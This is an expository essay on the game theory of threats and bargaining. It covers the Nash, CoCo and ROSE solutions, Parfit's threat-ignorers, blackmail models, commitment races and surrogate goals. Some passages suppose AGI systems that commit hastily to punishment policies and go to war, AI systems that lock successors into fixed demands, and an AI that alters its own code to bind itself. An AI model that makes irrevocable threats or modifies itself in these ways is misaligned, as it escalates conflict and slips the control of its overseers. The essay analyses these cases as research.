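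Nash's solution also gives sensible results for firms that collude to keep prices high. Suppose one firm could earn $100 as a monopolist and a rival with higher costs could earn $60. Each can threaten to flood the market and leave the other with nothing. An older solution that ignores what a threat costs the threatener gives them $50 each. Nash's solution gives the lower-cost firm $70 and its rival $30, because flooding the market would hurt the rival more.

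But the prices describe real power only if people can bind themselves to their threats. Alice would lose $500 by pressing the button after the talks had failed. Kohlberg and Neyman discuss a similar threat, in which one player can leave both with nothing by giving up a payoff of at least 1. In the equilibrium of the ordinary game, she doesn't use that option, and she gets 1 while the other player gets 5. Nash's solution gives them 3 each. Kohlberg and Neyman say that nobody can ignore such a threat in a cooperative process. That is true if she has committed herself to it, but otherwise the other player has a good reason to ignore it.

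Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, strengthened the case for the solution by developing a suggestion that Nash had made but not pursued. They also extended it to players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting. The solution therefore probably describes bargaining between a union and an employer better than a robbery.

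### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, found a simple way to compute the same solution. They split any two-player game into a cooperative part, in which both players receive the average of their payoffs, and a competitive part, which contains whatever is left over. For the button the split looks like this, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Original game | Cooperative part | Competitive part |
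|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice leaves the button alone** | $10,000, $10,000 | $10,000, $10,000 | $0, $0 |
| **Alice presses it** | $9,500, $0 | $4,750, $4,750 | $4,750, −$4,750 |

The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, is the best result in the cooperative part plus the value of the competitive part. Here, Alice and Bob each get $10,000, and Bob pays Alice $4,750.

In Kalai and Kalai's own example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where customers will buy 40 hot dogs, and a beach, where they will buy 100. One seller makes $1 a hot dog and the other makes $2. If both go to the same place, they share its customers equally. Together they earn the most, $240, when the $2 seller has the beach to himself. Under the CoCo value, he pays his rival $55 to stay at the airport. This seems reasonable, partly because the rival would have gone to the beach without a deal.

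When two players know each other's payoffs and can pay each other, the separate solutions of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten all agree with the CoCo value. Kalai and Kalai also proved that it is the only value that satisfies six conditions, including that the players achieve the largest possible total and that removing one of a player's options never makes her better off.

They address much of their discussion to an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair outcome, and they don't claim that the CoCo value describes how people bargain. An arbitrator who followed their rule would tell Bob to pay Alice $4,750 for not pressing her button. That recommendation is much harder to accept than an estimate of how much she could extort from him.

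### Paying people to build buttons

The pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor (2022) objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that dividing gains by the CoCo value gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting everyone else. If Alice had no button, she would profit by buying one for anything under $4,750. If Bob then bought an identical button, *v* would go back to zero, so neither would pay the other and both would have wasted the money they spent on buttons.

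Diffractor traces the problem to the condition about taking away options. An extra option can hurt the person who has it. In Chicken, for example, a driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If she gets a steering wheel, her opponent will demand that she sometimes swerve too.

To see how the condition supports Alice's claim, first suppose that she can't avoid pressing her button, and that Bob has an escape lever that would leave her with $14,750 and him with $5,250. He pulls it, because otherwise he gets nothing. Now suppose Alice can choose not to press. By the condition, an extra option can't make her worse off, so she must still get at least $14,750. They can reach the same division by a payment, so removing the lever doesn't change this result.

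Diffractor rejects the step that gives Alice her extra option. Bob might give up a great deal to escape an accident nobody could have prevented, but he needn't concede as much to someone who could leave him alone.

One commenter was uncomfortable with this objection because an agent that chooses whole policies can decide to drive straight whether or not it has a steering wheel, and it has every reason to choose the threat that gets it the best bargain. On this view, the fact that the agent would regret carrying out the threat is no reason to dismiss it, since that judges the policy from a point after the agent has chosen it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Alice can't be serious, but Bob could also choose a policy of never paying.

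### Kinder fallback points

Diffractor's first proposal keeps the equal split but restricts the fallback to a correlated equilibrium. This is a plan for both players' moves, which may depend on a shared random signal such as a coin toss, and neither player would gain by deviating from it alone. If the talks fail, each side does what is best for itself given what the other is doing, rather than something chosen only because it hurts the other.

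Alice loses $500 by pressing her button, so no equilibrium includes it. The fallback is therefore the status quo, and Bob pays nothing. A seller who isn't paid does best to keep her widget, so the widget still costs $15. The proposal in effect uses the textbook definition of a threat to set the fallback, since it excludes acts the speaker would have no reason to carry out.

It therefore has the same trouble with people who don't mind doing harm. Suppose Alice comes to enjoy pressing the button, and the enjoyment is worth $501 to her. She would now gain $1 by pressing it, so the fallback becomes the outcome in which she does. Bob then has to pay her $5,000.50, but he would pay nothing if the enjoyment were worth only $499. The commenter who defended threats pointed out that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining, but didn't think this was a very strong objection.

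Diffractor acknowledges two other problems. First, many games have several equilibria, with no obvious way to choose between them. The Chicken version of the widget sale has one equilibrium in which only the seller holds firm and another in which only the buyer does. The rule then allows any price from $13 to $17, the range they were arguing over. Second, when there are more than two players, what a group can get on its own depends on whether everyone else joins forces against it.

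Another suggestion in the comments was to use what actually happens when bargaining breaks down, which would give both sides a real reason to prefer the agreement. But if they always agree, nobody finds out what would have happened, so the commenter proposed relying on the observed results of talks that do fail.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed replacing the CoCo value with the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". With two players, a coin toss decides who moves first. Suppose Alice does. The amount she can extract with a given move is the largest total that she and Bob could then reach, minus the most Bob could then get by acting only in his own interest, because she must leave him at least that well off.

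Let *E*A be the most Alice can extract when she moves first, and *E*B the most Bob can extract when he moves first. Whoever moves second keeps the rest of the total. Alice's average payoff over the coin toss is therefore (*S* + *E*A − *E*B)/2. This is Nash's formula with *E*A − *E*B in place of *v*.

If Alice leaves the button alone, she and Bob have $20,000 between them, of which he can keep $10,000, so she can extract $10,000. If she presses it, the total is $9,500 and he has nothing, so she can extract only $9,500. *E*A is therefore $10,000. When Bob moves first, he has to leave Alice the $10,000 she could get by considering only her own interests, so *E*B is also $10,000. Alice ends up with $10,000 and Bob pays nothing. A more destructive button wouldn't help her, because it would destroy the money she hoped to extract. Diffractor proved more generally that giving every player free buttons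 for destroying the others' utility leaves the ROSE value unchanged.

If Alice would gain $1 by pressing, *E*A rises to $10,001 and *E*B falls to $9,999, so Bob pays her $1. The ROSE value compensates her only for what she gives up by leaving him alone. Unlike the kinder fallback, it doesn't jump when her preferences change slightly.

The table also applies all three rules to cases from earlier sections. In each case, one side decides what happens and the other can only pay.

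| | CoCo value | Kinder fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Button that costs Alice $500** | $4,750 | $0 | $0 |
| **Button that gains Alice $1** | $5,000.50 | $5,000.50 | $1 |
| **Letters whose publication costs the holder £100 and the victim £1,000** | £450 | £0 | £0 |
| **River diversion worth $300 to the landowner that costs the victim $1,000** | $650 | $650 | $300 |
| **Widget that the seller can hand over or keep** | $15 | $15 | $10 |

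The last row shows a drawback of the ROSE value. A seller in this position gets only her reservation price, so the buyer keeps the whole surplus. One reader described a baker who has already baked a loaf and will throw it away if he can't sell it. The baker would get a cent for it, and the reader asked how an honest baker was supposed to make a profit. The reader suggested that the baker could phone his customer before spending $1 on ingredients and get $1.01, which covers his costs but still leaves him almost no profit. The rule is more attractive when applied to Armstrong's bauble, because a seller with negligible costs would have to save the civilisation for next to nothing.

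The widget's price returns to $15 if we describe the sale as a game in which nothing happens unless both sides name the same price. Either side could then extract the full $10 by moving first. So the ROSE value of an ordinary sale depends on which moves we say the parties have, even when the widget's value to each party stays the same.

Another difficulty with bargains without money is that there may be several ROSE solutions, and the parties must still settle on one. Unusually, though, if each side's favourite agreement is still better for the other than no agreement, making the failure of the talks even worse doesn't change the solutions. Diffractor's example is finding out that anyone who fails to agree will be eaten by sharks. On this account, the only use of a fallback is to limit what the other side can demand, since you can walk away from anything worse.

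### Threats that depend on the answer

Diffractor's result about free buttons applies only to harm that Alice can do to Bob regardless of what he does. Suppose instead that she can wire the button to go off unless Bob transfers $1,000, and count the transfer as one of his moves. Then the most Bob can keep is $9,000, so she can extract $11,000. *E*B is still $10,000. Alice ends up with $10,500, so Bob pays $500, half of what she demanded. If she demands everything he has, he pays $5,000, which is more than he would pay under the CoCo value.

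The payment depends on how much Alice demands, and making the punishment worse doesn't increase it. Diffractor considers this a big improvement on the CoCo value, under which worse punishments earn more. But "pay or I'll shoot" is a threat of this kind, so a robber who can bind himself to shoot only if his victim refuses will still make money. Diffractor later reported finding another candidate that provably avoids the problem, but said it needed a lot of work.

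Even a perfect rule would help only if both sides followed it. If Alice expects $4,750 because she uses the CoCo value, and Bob offers nothing because he uses the ROSE value, the talks may fail and she may press the button. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* addresses this problem for early artificial general intelligences, which might make incompatible demands in high-stakes negotiations. It looks for changes to how such agents bargain that would make failure less harmful and leave neither side worse off, but doesn't propose a new way to divide the gains.

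## Whether refusing threats can be made to deter them

Bob would have nothing to fear from Alice's button if she knew from the start that he would never pay. Pressing it costs her $500, so she can only lose by making a threat she expects him to refuse. Suppose she has to bind herself before finding out what he'll do. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he refuses, so the threat is worth making only if she puts the chance of a refusal below 2/3. This threshold is the threatener's counterpart to Ellsberg's critical risk, and it means that Alice can be deterred without being certain that Bob will refuse.

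The argument for refusing all threats is that a threatener who foresees a refusal leaves you alone, while a trader who foresees one takes his business elsewhere. The reputation test relies on the same difference. An agent that refuses all threats and accepts good trades loses nothing, provided that threateners foresee its refusals and change their plans. Whether threateners would do so is much less clear than it looks.

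### Parfit's threat-ignorers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines people who can't deceive one another and never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Threats, which he distinguishes from warnings much as Schelling does, are useless among such people because everyone knows that nobody would carry them out.

Suppose one person becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats. Everyone believes him because they can see that he has changed. He can demand the largest share of any joint project by threatening not to take part. He can even enslave the others by threatening to destroy them along with himself. Parfit's remedy is to become a "threat-ignorer", who ignores threats even when doing so will be worse for her. A threat-fulfiller who could see that she had changed would leave her alone, since he would otherwise have to carry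 out his threat even though doing so would be worse for him.

In Parfit's main example, two people share a desert island, and one forces the other to work as his slave by threatening to blow it up. Killing the master wouldn't help, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number. The slave frees himself by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. One day the former master forgets that threats no longer work, demands a coconut, and threatens to blow them both up if he doesn't get it. The former slave refuses, knowing what will happen, and they both die.

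Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but irrational to act on it, since refusing was disastrous for the slave and better for nobody. Someone who chooses by policy would reply that a slave who would hand over the coconut was never a threat-ignorer, and so would never have been freed. That is a good point about why the disposition worked, but both sides have to accept that a policy of refusal sometimes has very bad results, because threateners forget things and make mistakes.

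Parfit remarks in passing that the master foolishly did not threaten to ignore any such change in the slave. If the master had said in time that he would blow up the island even if the slave became a threat-ignorer, becoming one would have been much more dangerous. The slave's escape therefore depended partly on acting first.

An appendix to the book compares what people gain from each disposition. Ignoring threats only prevents losses, so a threat-ignorer never ends up better off than if there had been no threat-fulfillers. A threat-fulfiller can end up better off, and gains most when nobody else ignores threats. Parfit concludes that each person would probably do best to acquire both dispositions, though everyone might be worse off if everyone did.

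In real life, people can't easily see each other's dispositions. Someone who ignores a threat when they have little to lose proves little, because anyone who wanted a reputation for refusing would do the same. Parfit observes that people disposed to fulfill their threats should welcome infallible lie detectors, and the same goes for people who want others to know that they will refuse.

### The Blackmail Equation

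*The Blackmail Equation* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. In the model, a Baron has had an affair with a Countess. Exposure would lower each one's payoff by 100, and a payment would transfer 10 from the Countess to the Baron. Payoffs are written with the Baron's first.

| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron reveals the affair** | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
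| **Baron keeps quiet** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The Baron acts after she has paid or refused, so he can decide in advance how he will respond to each. This gives him four tactics. If the Countess takes his tactic as a fixed fact and picks her best reply, the results are as follows:

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blackmail** | Keeps quiet | Reveals | Pay | 10, −10 |
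| **Not-a-word** | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| **Blabbermouth** | Reveals | Reveals | Refuse | −100, −100 |
| **Anti-blackmail** | Reveals | Keeps quiet | Refuse | 0, 0 |

Blackmail is the only tactic that earns the blackmailer anything, so he commits himself to it and his victim pays. As in Schelling's toast example, it doesn't matter how much carrying out the threat would hurt him. Armstrong's Baron could even threaten to sell his children into slavery and burn down his palace as well.

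The Baron succeeds because of how the two of them reason. Armstrong writes both as short computer programs that can read each other. The Baron's program works out how the Countess would reply to each tactic, then picks the tactic that is best for him. Her program finds out which tactic he has chosen, treats it as fixed and picks her best reply.

If we reverse their positions, the Countess wins. She now works out how he would respond to each rule she might follow, while he treats her rule as settled. If her rule is to pay blackmailers, he blackmails her and she loses 10. If her rule is never to pay, he would lose 100 and gain nothing by revealing the affair, so he keeps quiet. She therefore adopts the second rule and loses nothing, though, as Parfit's argument implies, this only returns her to where she started.

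Yudkowsky calls the winning position a "superior epistemic vantage". Whoever holds it can make their choice depend on the other party's, and correctly expects the other party to treat the holder's choice as fixed. The position is useful for more than threats. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, a predictor called Omega puts a large sum in one box only if it foresees that you will leave a second box alone. Armstrong counts Omega as holding the vantage too, because you have to accept its rule and choose accordingly.

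Two agents can't hold this position over each other. The Baron holds it only if the Countess treats his tactic as settled, but to hold it over him, she would have to choose her rule by working out how he would change his tactic in response. In Armstrong's illustration, the Baron says he will tell if she doesn't pay or if she tries to stop him from blackmailing her. She says she will never pay if he blackmails her or tells anyone. The model doesn't determine which of them will get their way.

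One commenter pointed out that the workshop had shown only that a Countess who reasons in a particular way can be blackmailed. Another objected that the model assumes away the hardest part of the problem, which is making the commitment credible. Both criticisms are fair. The model shows why the vantage matters, but it assigns it to one of the players without explaining how that player could get it.

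### Races to commit first

If the party that makes the other adapt wins, both have a reason to commit quickly. One commenter on Armstrong's post said that whoever commits first wins. Once the Baron has bound himself to tell if the Countess doesn't pay, she gains nothing by vowing not to pay, because that would only commit her to losing 100. Another replied that there is no "first" for an agent that runs on code, since its program already determines how it will respond to everything. A third explained that the outcome depends on which party learns of the other's commitment while still free to respond to it.

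The commenters also discussed avoiding the race by choosing policies. An agent that does this acts as though it had already made any commitment it wishes it had made. A Baron who can read the program of a Countess like this will see that threatening her is pointless.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the race in general terms, as arising among agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. Such an agent submits to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. This gives it a reason to commit itself early, before it has thought much about the other party, since even thinking about what that party might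 do is a way of learning about its commitments.

Hasty commitments can clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial general intelligences each decide, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. They meet many years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war. Neither wanted to exploit anyone, and both had adopted the kind of policy recommended at the start of this section, but they defined bullying differently.

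Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem. People rarely manage to bind themselves so firmly. For example, a toddler who threatens to hold her breath until she gets candy can't actually do it. An AI system might be able to bind itself more firmly by altering its own code.

A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, claimed that an artificial superintelligence could avoid the race by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the scheme might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Committing before simulating the other party does keep an agent from giving in to threats it would otherwise have foreseen. But if both sides do this, they commit blindly, as Kokotajlo's two systems did.

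### Why the threatener can reason the same way

Anthony DiGiovanni objects in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that you can't count on determining the other agent's response. A policy of refusal deters a threatener only if he adapts his policy to yours. You refuse to adapt yours to his because targets who adapt to threats get exploited, but he can reason the same way. If he drops his threat whenever he foresees a refusal, every target will refuse, so he too has a reason to commit to his policy and leave the adapting to you.

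The payoffs in Armstrong's model can illustrate this. Suppose the Baron and the Countess can each bind themselves now or wait and adapt to what the other does. If both wait, assume each is equally likely to get their way later, so on average he gains 5 and she loses 5.

| | Countess waits | Countess binds herself to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron waits** | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |
| **Baron binds himself to blackmail** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

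This is another game of Chicken. The Baron does better to bind himself if he thinks there is less than a 1 in 21 chance that the Countess has done so. Her threshold is 1 in 19. If each thinks there is a 1 in 25 chance that the other is bound, both bind themselves and the affair comes out.

In hindsight, the Baron should have waited, but he had to act on what he believed at the time, and given those beliefs the gamble was a good one. DiGiovanni thinks many people who expect refusal to deter threats overlook this distinction. They show that threatening an agent known to refuse wouldn't be worthwhile, and conclude that nobody would threaten such an agent.

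Choosing by policy doesn't remove the difficulty, since two agents choosing policies at the same time are still in effect playing Chicken. They might avoid a collision if they reasoned so similarly that each could infer the other's choice from its own. DiGiovanni doubts that sharing a decision theory would be enough, because the agents could start with different beliefs or notice different evidence. He expects very capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, but for other reasons.

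*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) describes a trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns about its opponent can avoid a collision, but the opponent can exploit that dependence. Yudkowsky replied that a policy-choosing agent should never need to fear information, since it can respond to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the past self still has to decide which facts its later actions should depend on. Agents with different starting beliefs will decide this differently, and their policies may clash.

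Greater intelligence may not help much. Soto compares the problem to Go, in which a strong enough program can reliably beat any human but doesn't get better at beating a copy of itself. As agents become smarter, they find better ways to coordinate and also better ways to take a little more than their share.

One commenter worked through the reasoning with an imaginary player called HawkBot, which always drives straight in Chicken. If you would swerve for HawkBot, your opponents have a reason to turn themselves into HawkBots. But if you would drive straight at it, you are a HawkBot yourself, and two HawkBots always crash, so neither response can be right against every opponent.

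DiGiovanni and Mikhail Samin returned to the question in 2026 in the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which DiGiovanni wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Samin, a forum writer who thinks that agents that choose policies can deter threats, expected smart agents to solve the problem easily, since threatening them wouldn't benefit the threatener. DiGiovanni answered that a threatener might have committed to a threat while expecting the target to follow a different policy. In the agenda's version of Schelling's crossing letters, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done.

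DiGiovanni makes the stronger argument. A policy of refusing threats can deter a threatener who learns of it in time, but the target can't guarantee that just by adopting the policy.

### What might favour the target

Some people accept that the two positions look alike but think other facts favour the target. Targets have a common interest, because each refusal makes threats a little less profitable, which benefits the other targets. They have reason to agree to refuse together, like tenants who face the same landlord. Threateners have a common interest too, because each threat carried out makes the next one more believable. But a payment only moves money from the target to the threatener, and a refusal can leave both worse off, so targets as a group stand to lose more than threateners stand to gain. People who might find themselves on either side would also have reason to prefer a world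 without threats.

In the discussion of commitment races, one commenter argued that bullying works among agents that consider only consequences, but that a bully wastes resources on fights if many of the others have defences against exploitation, perhaps from evolution or culture. Those agents may also join forces against the bully before it has done anything. This plausibly explains why threats are fairly rare in ordinary life, but it depends on the mix of agents in the population.

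A commenter who raised the symmetry objection against Samin thought that cooperation among targets might favor targets and that other facts might favor threateners, but found neither case strong enough to rely on. Another forum writer tried to work out what two very advanced agents would do if nothing distinguished their positions. The writer's best guess was that they would compromise, so that if only one could blackmail the other, it would make half the threats it could have made and the other would give in every time. The writer disliked this conclusion but couldn't see how logic alone would rule it out.

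### Boulders and clerks

A different reply is that you should yield to a rigid agent only if it didn't become rigid in order to make you yield. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* proposed an early version, in which the Countess should give in only to people who would blackmail her even if they knew she would refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way. This is stricter than the rock test because it also depends on how the speaker came to have their present motives.

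Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, tested the idea on a boulder that rolls towards your car. You obviously swerve, as you would for a charging animal too stupid to predict what you will do. But if you do, other agents have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders or animals. Samin replied that you should swerve if the boulder fell by itself, but not if someone sent it, or turned themselves into it, because they expected drivers to swerve.

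This is less clear if you don't know whether the boulder was pushed or fell by itself. Suppose you lose 10 by swerving and 100 by colliding. If you always swerve, you lose 10 to every boulder, whereas if you never swerve, you lose 100 to each one that falls by itself and nothing to the others, assuming that the people who would have pushed them foresee your policy and don't. Never swerving is better only if it deters more than nine pushed boulders for every one that falls. On an ordinary mountain road, swerving is the better policy, and someone who can make a push look like a rockfall can exploit it.

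Another commenter suggested that an agent doesn't need to make itself as unresponsive as a boulder if it can send a representative who is. Companies employ customer service clerks who keep their jobs by sending complainants away with nothing and who never refer a call to a superior. Bargaining with such a clerk is pointless because the clerk will give the same answer whatever you do. One response is that the relevant agent is whoever sent the clerk, so what matters is whether the company would have given different instructions if it had expected customers to reject its offers.

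This is the right question, but a customer on the telephone can't easily answer it. The company may have limited the clerk's authority in order to wear customers down, because it doesn't trust junior staff with its money, or both. One customer's refusal is also unlikely to change instructions that the company wrote for thousands of calls. As Samin pointed out, a policy-choosing agent doesn't need a clerk, because it can bargain as if it had a clerk's restrictions.

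A Countess who refuses to yield to deliberately rigid blackmailers has made herself rigid so that they will yield to her. The Baron could likewise refuse to back down for anyone who became a threat-ignorer to deter him. Parfit's slave master neglected to make this threat. To explain why her rigidity should prevail over the Baron's, we would have to point out that she is protecting the situation that existed before his demand, while he is trying to change it. That may well be the right answer, but it relies on treating the earlier situation as the baseline.

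### One side's deterrent is the other's threat

If everyone ignored threats, nobody could use them to deter aggression either. In *The Blackmail Equation*, the Countess's brother, an Archduke, can tell the Baron, "If you blackmail my sister, I will shoot you." If shooting the Baron would also harm the Archduke, this is a threat by the textbook definition. It protects the Countess only if the Baron responds to threats, and he could decide to ignore them just as easily as she could.

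Yudkowsky recommends both refusing threats and making commitments that deter aggression, and readers have noticed a tension between the two. One reader compared a robber who will blow up a bank unless it pays him with a bank whose policy is to blow itself up if anyone robs it. Each proposes something terrible for both sides in order to influence the other. The reader considered distinguishing them by morality, but rejected this because decision theory is supposed to work for agents with any goals. Another reader thought the characters in Yudkowsky's stories threaten only those whose values are incompatible with their own. Even if that is true, it doesn't help the other side tell a deterrent from an attempt at extortion.

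Samin accepts that a punishment that exists only to deter people wouldn't work on smarter agents, a surprising consequence for criminal law. Someone objected that the state has an interest in punishing an offender anyway, as an example to others, so even a very clever individual should take the law seriously. The objection is convincing for a single offender, but it might not hold if a whole population refused together.

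Parfit points out that the strong can often harm the weak without making themselves worse off. In his terms they are then using warnings, and ignoring threats doesn't protect the weak from warnings. But if the weak acquire a weapon that would destroy both sides, and visibly become threat-fulfillers, they can defend themselves. He suggests that this may partly explain why General Gallois, a French strategist, welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons. The strong could then remove this defence by becoming threat-ignorers, which would leave everyone in greater danger. A universal policy of ignoring threats would therefore favour whoever can harm others with the least harm to themselves.

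Parfit thinks the right disposition depends on the circumstances. If other people's intentions are bad enough, he thinks we ought perhaps to become threat-fulfillers to deter them. If people with bad intentions have already become threat-fulfillers, he thinks we could claim a moral duty to ignore their threats. This is sensible advice for someone who can identify the aggressor, but in a dispute like the Cuban missile crisis, each side thought it was deterring the other.

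### Making threats less harmful

Other researchers try to limit the damage from threats that are carried out, rather than deter threats. Caspar Oesterheld proposed one method in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" the following year, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose Bob bargains through an AI agent. He makes the agent care about some harmless event, such as Alice shredding a certain piece of paper, exactly as much as it cares about losing his $10,000. If shredding the paper costs Alice less than pressing her button, she'll prefer to threaten that instead. The agent gives in as often as it would have to the original threat, so she has no reason to object. But if it refuses and she carries out her threat, Bob keeps his money.

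Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in 2022 as "safe Pareto improvements", which leave everyone at least as well off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. DiGiovanni and colleagues give another example in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), where the parties bargain through computer programs that can renegotiate. If the programs' original demands would lead to conflict, each program proposes an outcome better for both parties, and they adopt it if the proposals match.

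*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies surrogate goals to LLM-based agents and contrasts them with a commitment never to give in. Unlike that commitment, a surrogate goal doesn't harm the threatener, and nobody has to work out who has the stronger bargaining position. However, Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the piece of paper. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* adds that parties who expect conflict to do less damage may demand more, in which case the other side may not agree to take part. It also suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

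## Accepting unfair demands only some of the time

An agent that refuses every unfair demand suffers the full loss from refusing whenever the other side makes a mistake, honestly disagrees about what is fair, or won't back down. Yudkowsky has proposed reducing this loss by accepting unfair demands some of the time, but just rarely enough that the other side doesn't expect to gain by making them.

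In his online novel *Planecrash*, children learn this policy by playing an ultimatum game with 12 jellychips, in which the fair division is six each. If the first child proposes to keep 7, the second should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The first child then gets slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 chips on average, and would have done better to propose an equal split. If the first child proposes to keep 8, the second should accept with a probability a little further below 6/8, so the first child gets even less on average.

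The teachers in the story stress that this is not retaliation. A child who proposes to keep 7 may have made an honest mistake, and the second child refuses only often enough to stop anyone from profiting by exaggerating their fair share. Nobody takes a refusal personally, because all the children know they are following the same rule. A child who isn't sure what is fair sometimes offers an extra chip, and the other sometimes gives one back.

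Yudkowsky had arrived at part of the idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In its example, one player thinks 12 points each would be fair, while the other thinks she should get 11 and he should get 13. If she accepted 11 and 13, she would reward people for skewing their ideas of fairness. But she can safely accept 10 for herself and 11 for him, because he then gets less than the 12 she considers fair. He can safely accept too, because she gets less than the 11 he considers fair for her. Refusing at random produces similar results even when only one proposal is available.

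*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a formula for a $10 game in which $5 each is fair. The responder accepts an offer of *q* dollars, below $5, with probability (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01. She accepts $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer averages about $4.98 and she averages about $3.32. The exponent makes the proposer's average fall slightly as he offers less. Without it, his average would be the same for every offer below $5. A commenter on the earlier post had pointed out that such a proposer has no reason to avoid the offer that is worst for the responder, and that even a slight dislike of her would make him choose it.

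### The general formula

In 2024 Mikhail Samin extended the rule from dividing money to any game in which one side demands more than its fair share. His examples fit a single formula. Let *f* be the proposer's gain at the fair outcome, *d* the proposer's gain if the responder meets the demand, and *c* the cost to the proposer if the responder refuses. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the demand earns the proposer *pd* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. The demand doesn't pay if this is less than *f*:

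*pd* − (1 − *p*)*c* < *f*, and therefore *p* < (*f* + *c*)/(*d* + *c*).

The top of the fraction is how much more utility the proposer gets from the fair outcome than from a refusal, and the bottom is how much more it gets from its full demand than from a refusal. Multiplying all the proposer's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the fraction unchanged. A responder who already knows which outcome is fair therefore doesn't need a common scale of utility to apply the rule.

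In the $10 game, a proposer who offers a 6–4 split gets $6 if the responder accepts and nothing if she refuses, whereas a fair split would give the proposer $5. The responder should therefore accept with a probability just below 5/6. If a widget seller asks for $17 when $15 is fair, the seller would gain $7 at the asking price and $5 at the fair price, so the buyer should accept with a probability just below 5/7.

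Samin also applies the rule to a game of Chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. Both get nothing if both swerve, and both lose 100 if they crash. The drivers could fairly toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of (5 − 1)/2 = 2. If one driver instead commits to going straight, the formula gives (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), so the other should swerve about 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages about 1.85, slightly less than from the coin toss. The other driver loses about 4 on average, but would lose 100 by never swerving.

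In the last case, from Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000, and pressing her button costs her $500. If the fair outcome is the status quo, she should expect to gain nothing, so Bob can pay with a probability just below 500/1,500, or 1/3. This matches the earlier result that her threat is profitable only if the chance of refusal is below 2/3. If she wouldn't press the button, a refusal costs her nothing, so Bob should never pay.

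| Demand | *f* | *d* | *c* | Accept with a probability just below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$6 out of $10** | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5/6 |
| **$17 for the widget** | 5 | 7 | 0 | 5/7 |
| **"Swerve, because I won't"** | 2 | 5 | 100 | 102/105 |
| **$1,000, if Alice would press the button** | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 1/3 |
| **$1,000, if she would not** | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

### Lopsided threats

The formula ignores the responder's own losses. This hardly matters in Chicken, because a crash hurts both drivers equally and a 3% chance of one is enough to make the commitment unprofitable. But in the button case, Alice risks only $500 while Bob risks $10,000. If she makes her demand despite his policy, he loses $1,000 a third of the time and $10,000 the rest of the time, which averages $7,000. That is only somewhat better than never paying, and much worse than always paying. The responder does worst under this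 rule against someone like a robber, who can do great harm while risking little himself.

Retaliation reduces the victim's average loss under this rule. In the version where Bob also has a button, he can destroy $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself. If he is certain to use it after she presses hers, a refusal costs her $2,500, and he can pay up to 5/7 of the time without making her demand profitable. His average loss falls from $7,000 to about $3,860, if we again allow him to go into debt.

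Alice has a reason to exaggerate what pressing the button would cost her. If Bob believes the cost is $5,000, he will pay about 5/6 of the time, and since the true cost is $500, she makes $750 on average. Under Nash's 1953 solution, by contrast, a higher cost would have weakened her position. Samin's advice is never to give in to a threat from someone whose payoffs you know nothing about. If you know a little, you can give in with a probability low enough that you're sure the threat isn't profitable. Bob would calculate that probability from the lowest plausible cost to Alice.

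### Choosing the fair outcome

The same formula applies to a hard bargain over a widget and a threat to destroy somebody's savings, so an agent that uses it doesn't have to classify the demand first. But the agent does have to choose *f*, and most of the earlier disagreements about threats become disagreements about how to choose it.

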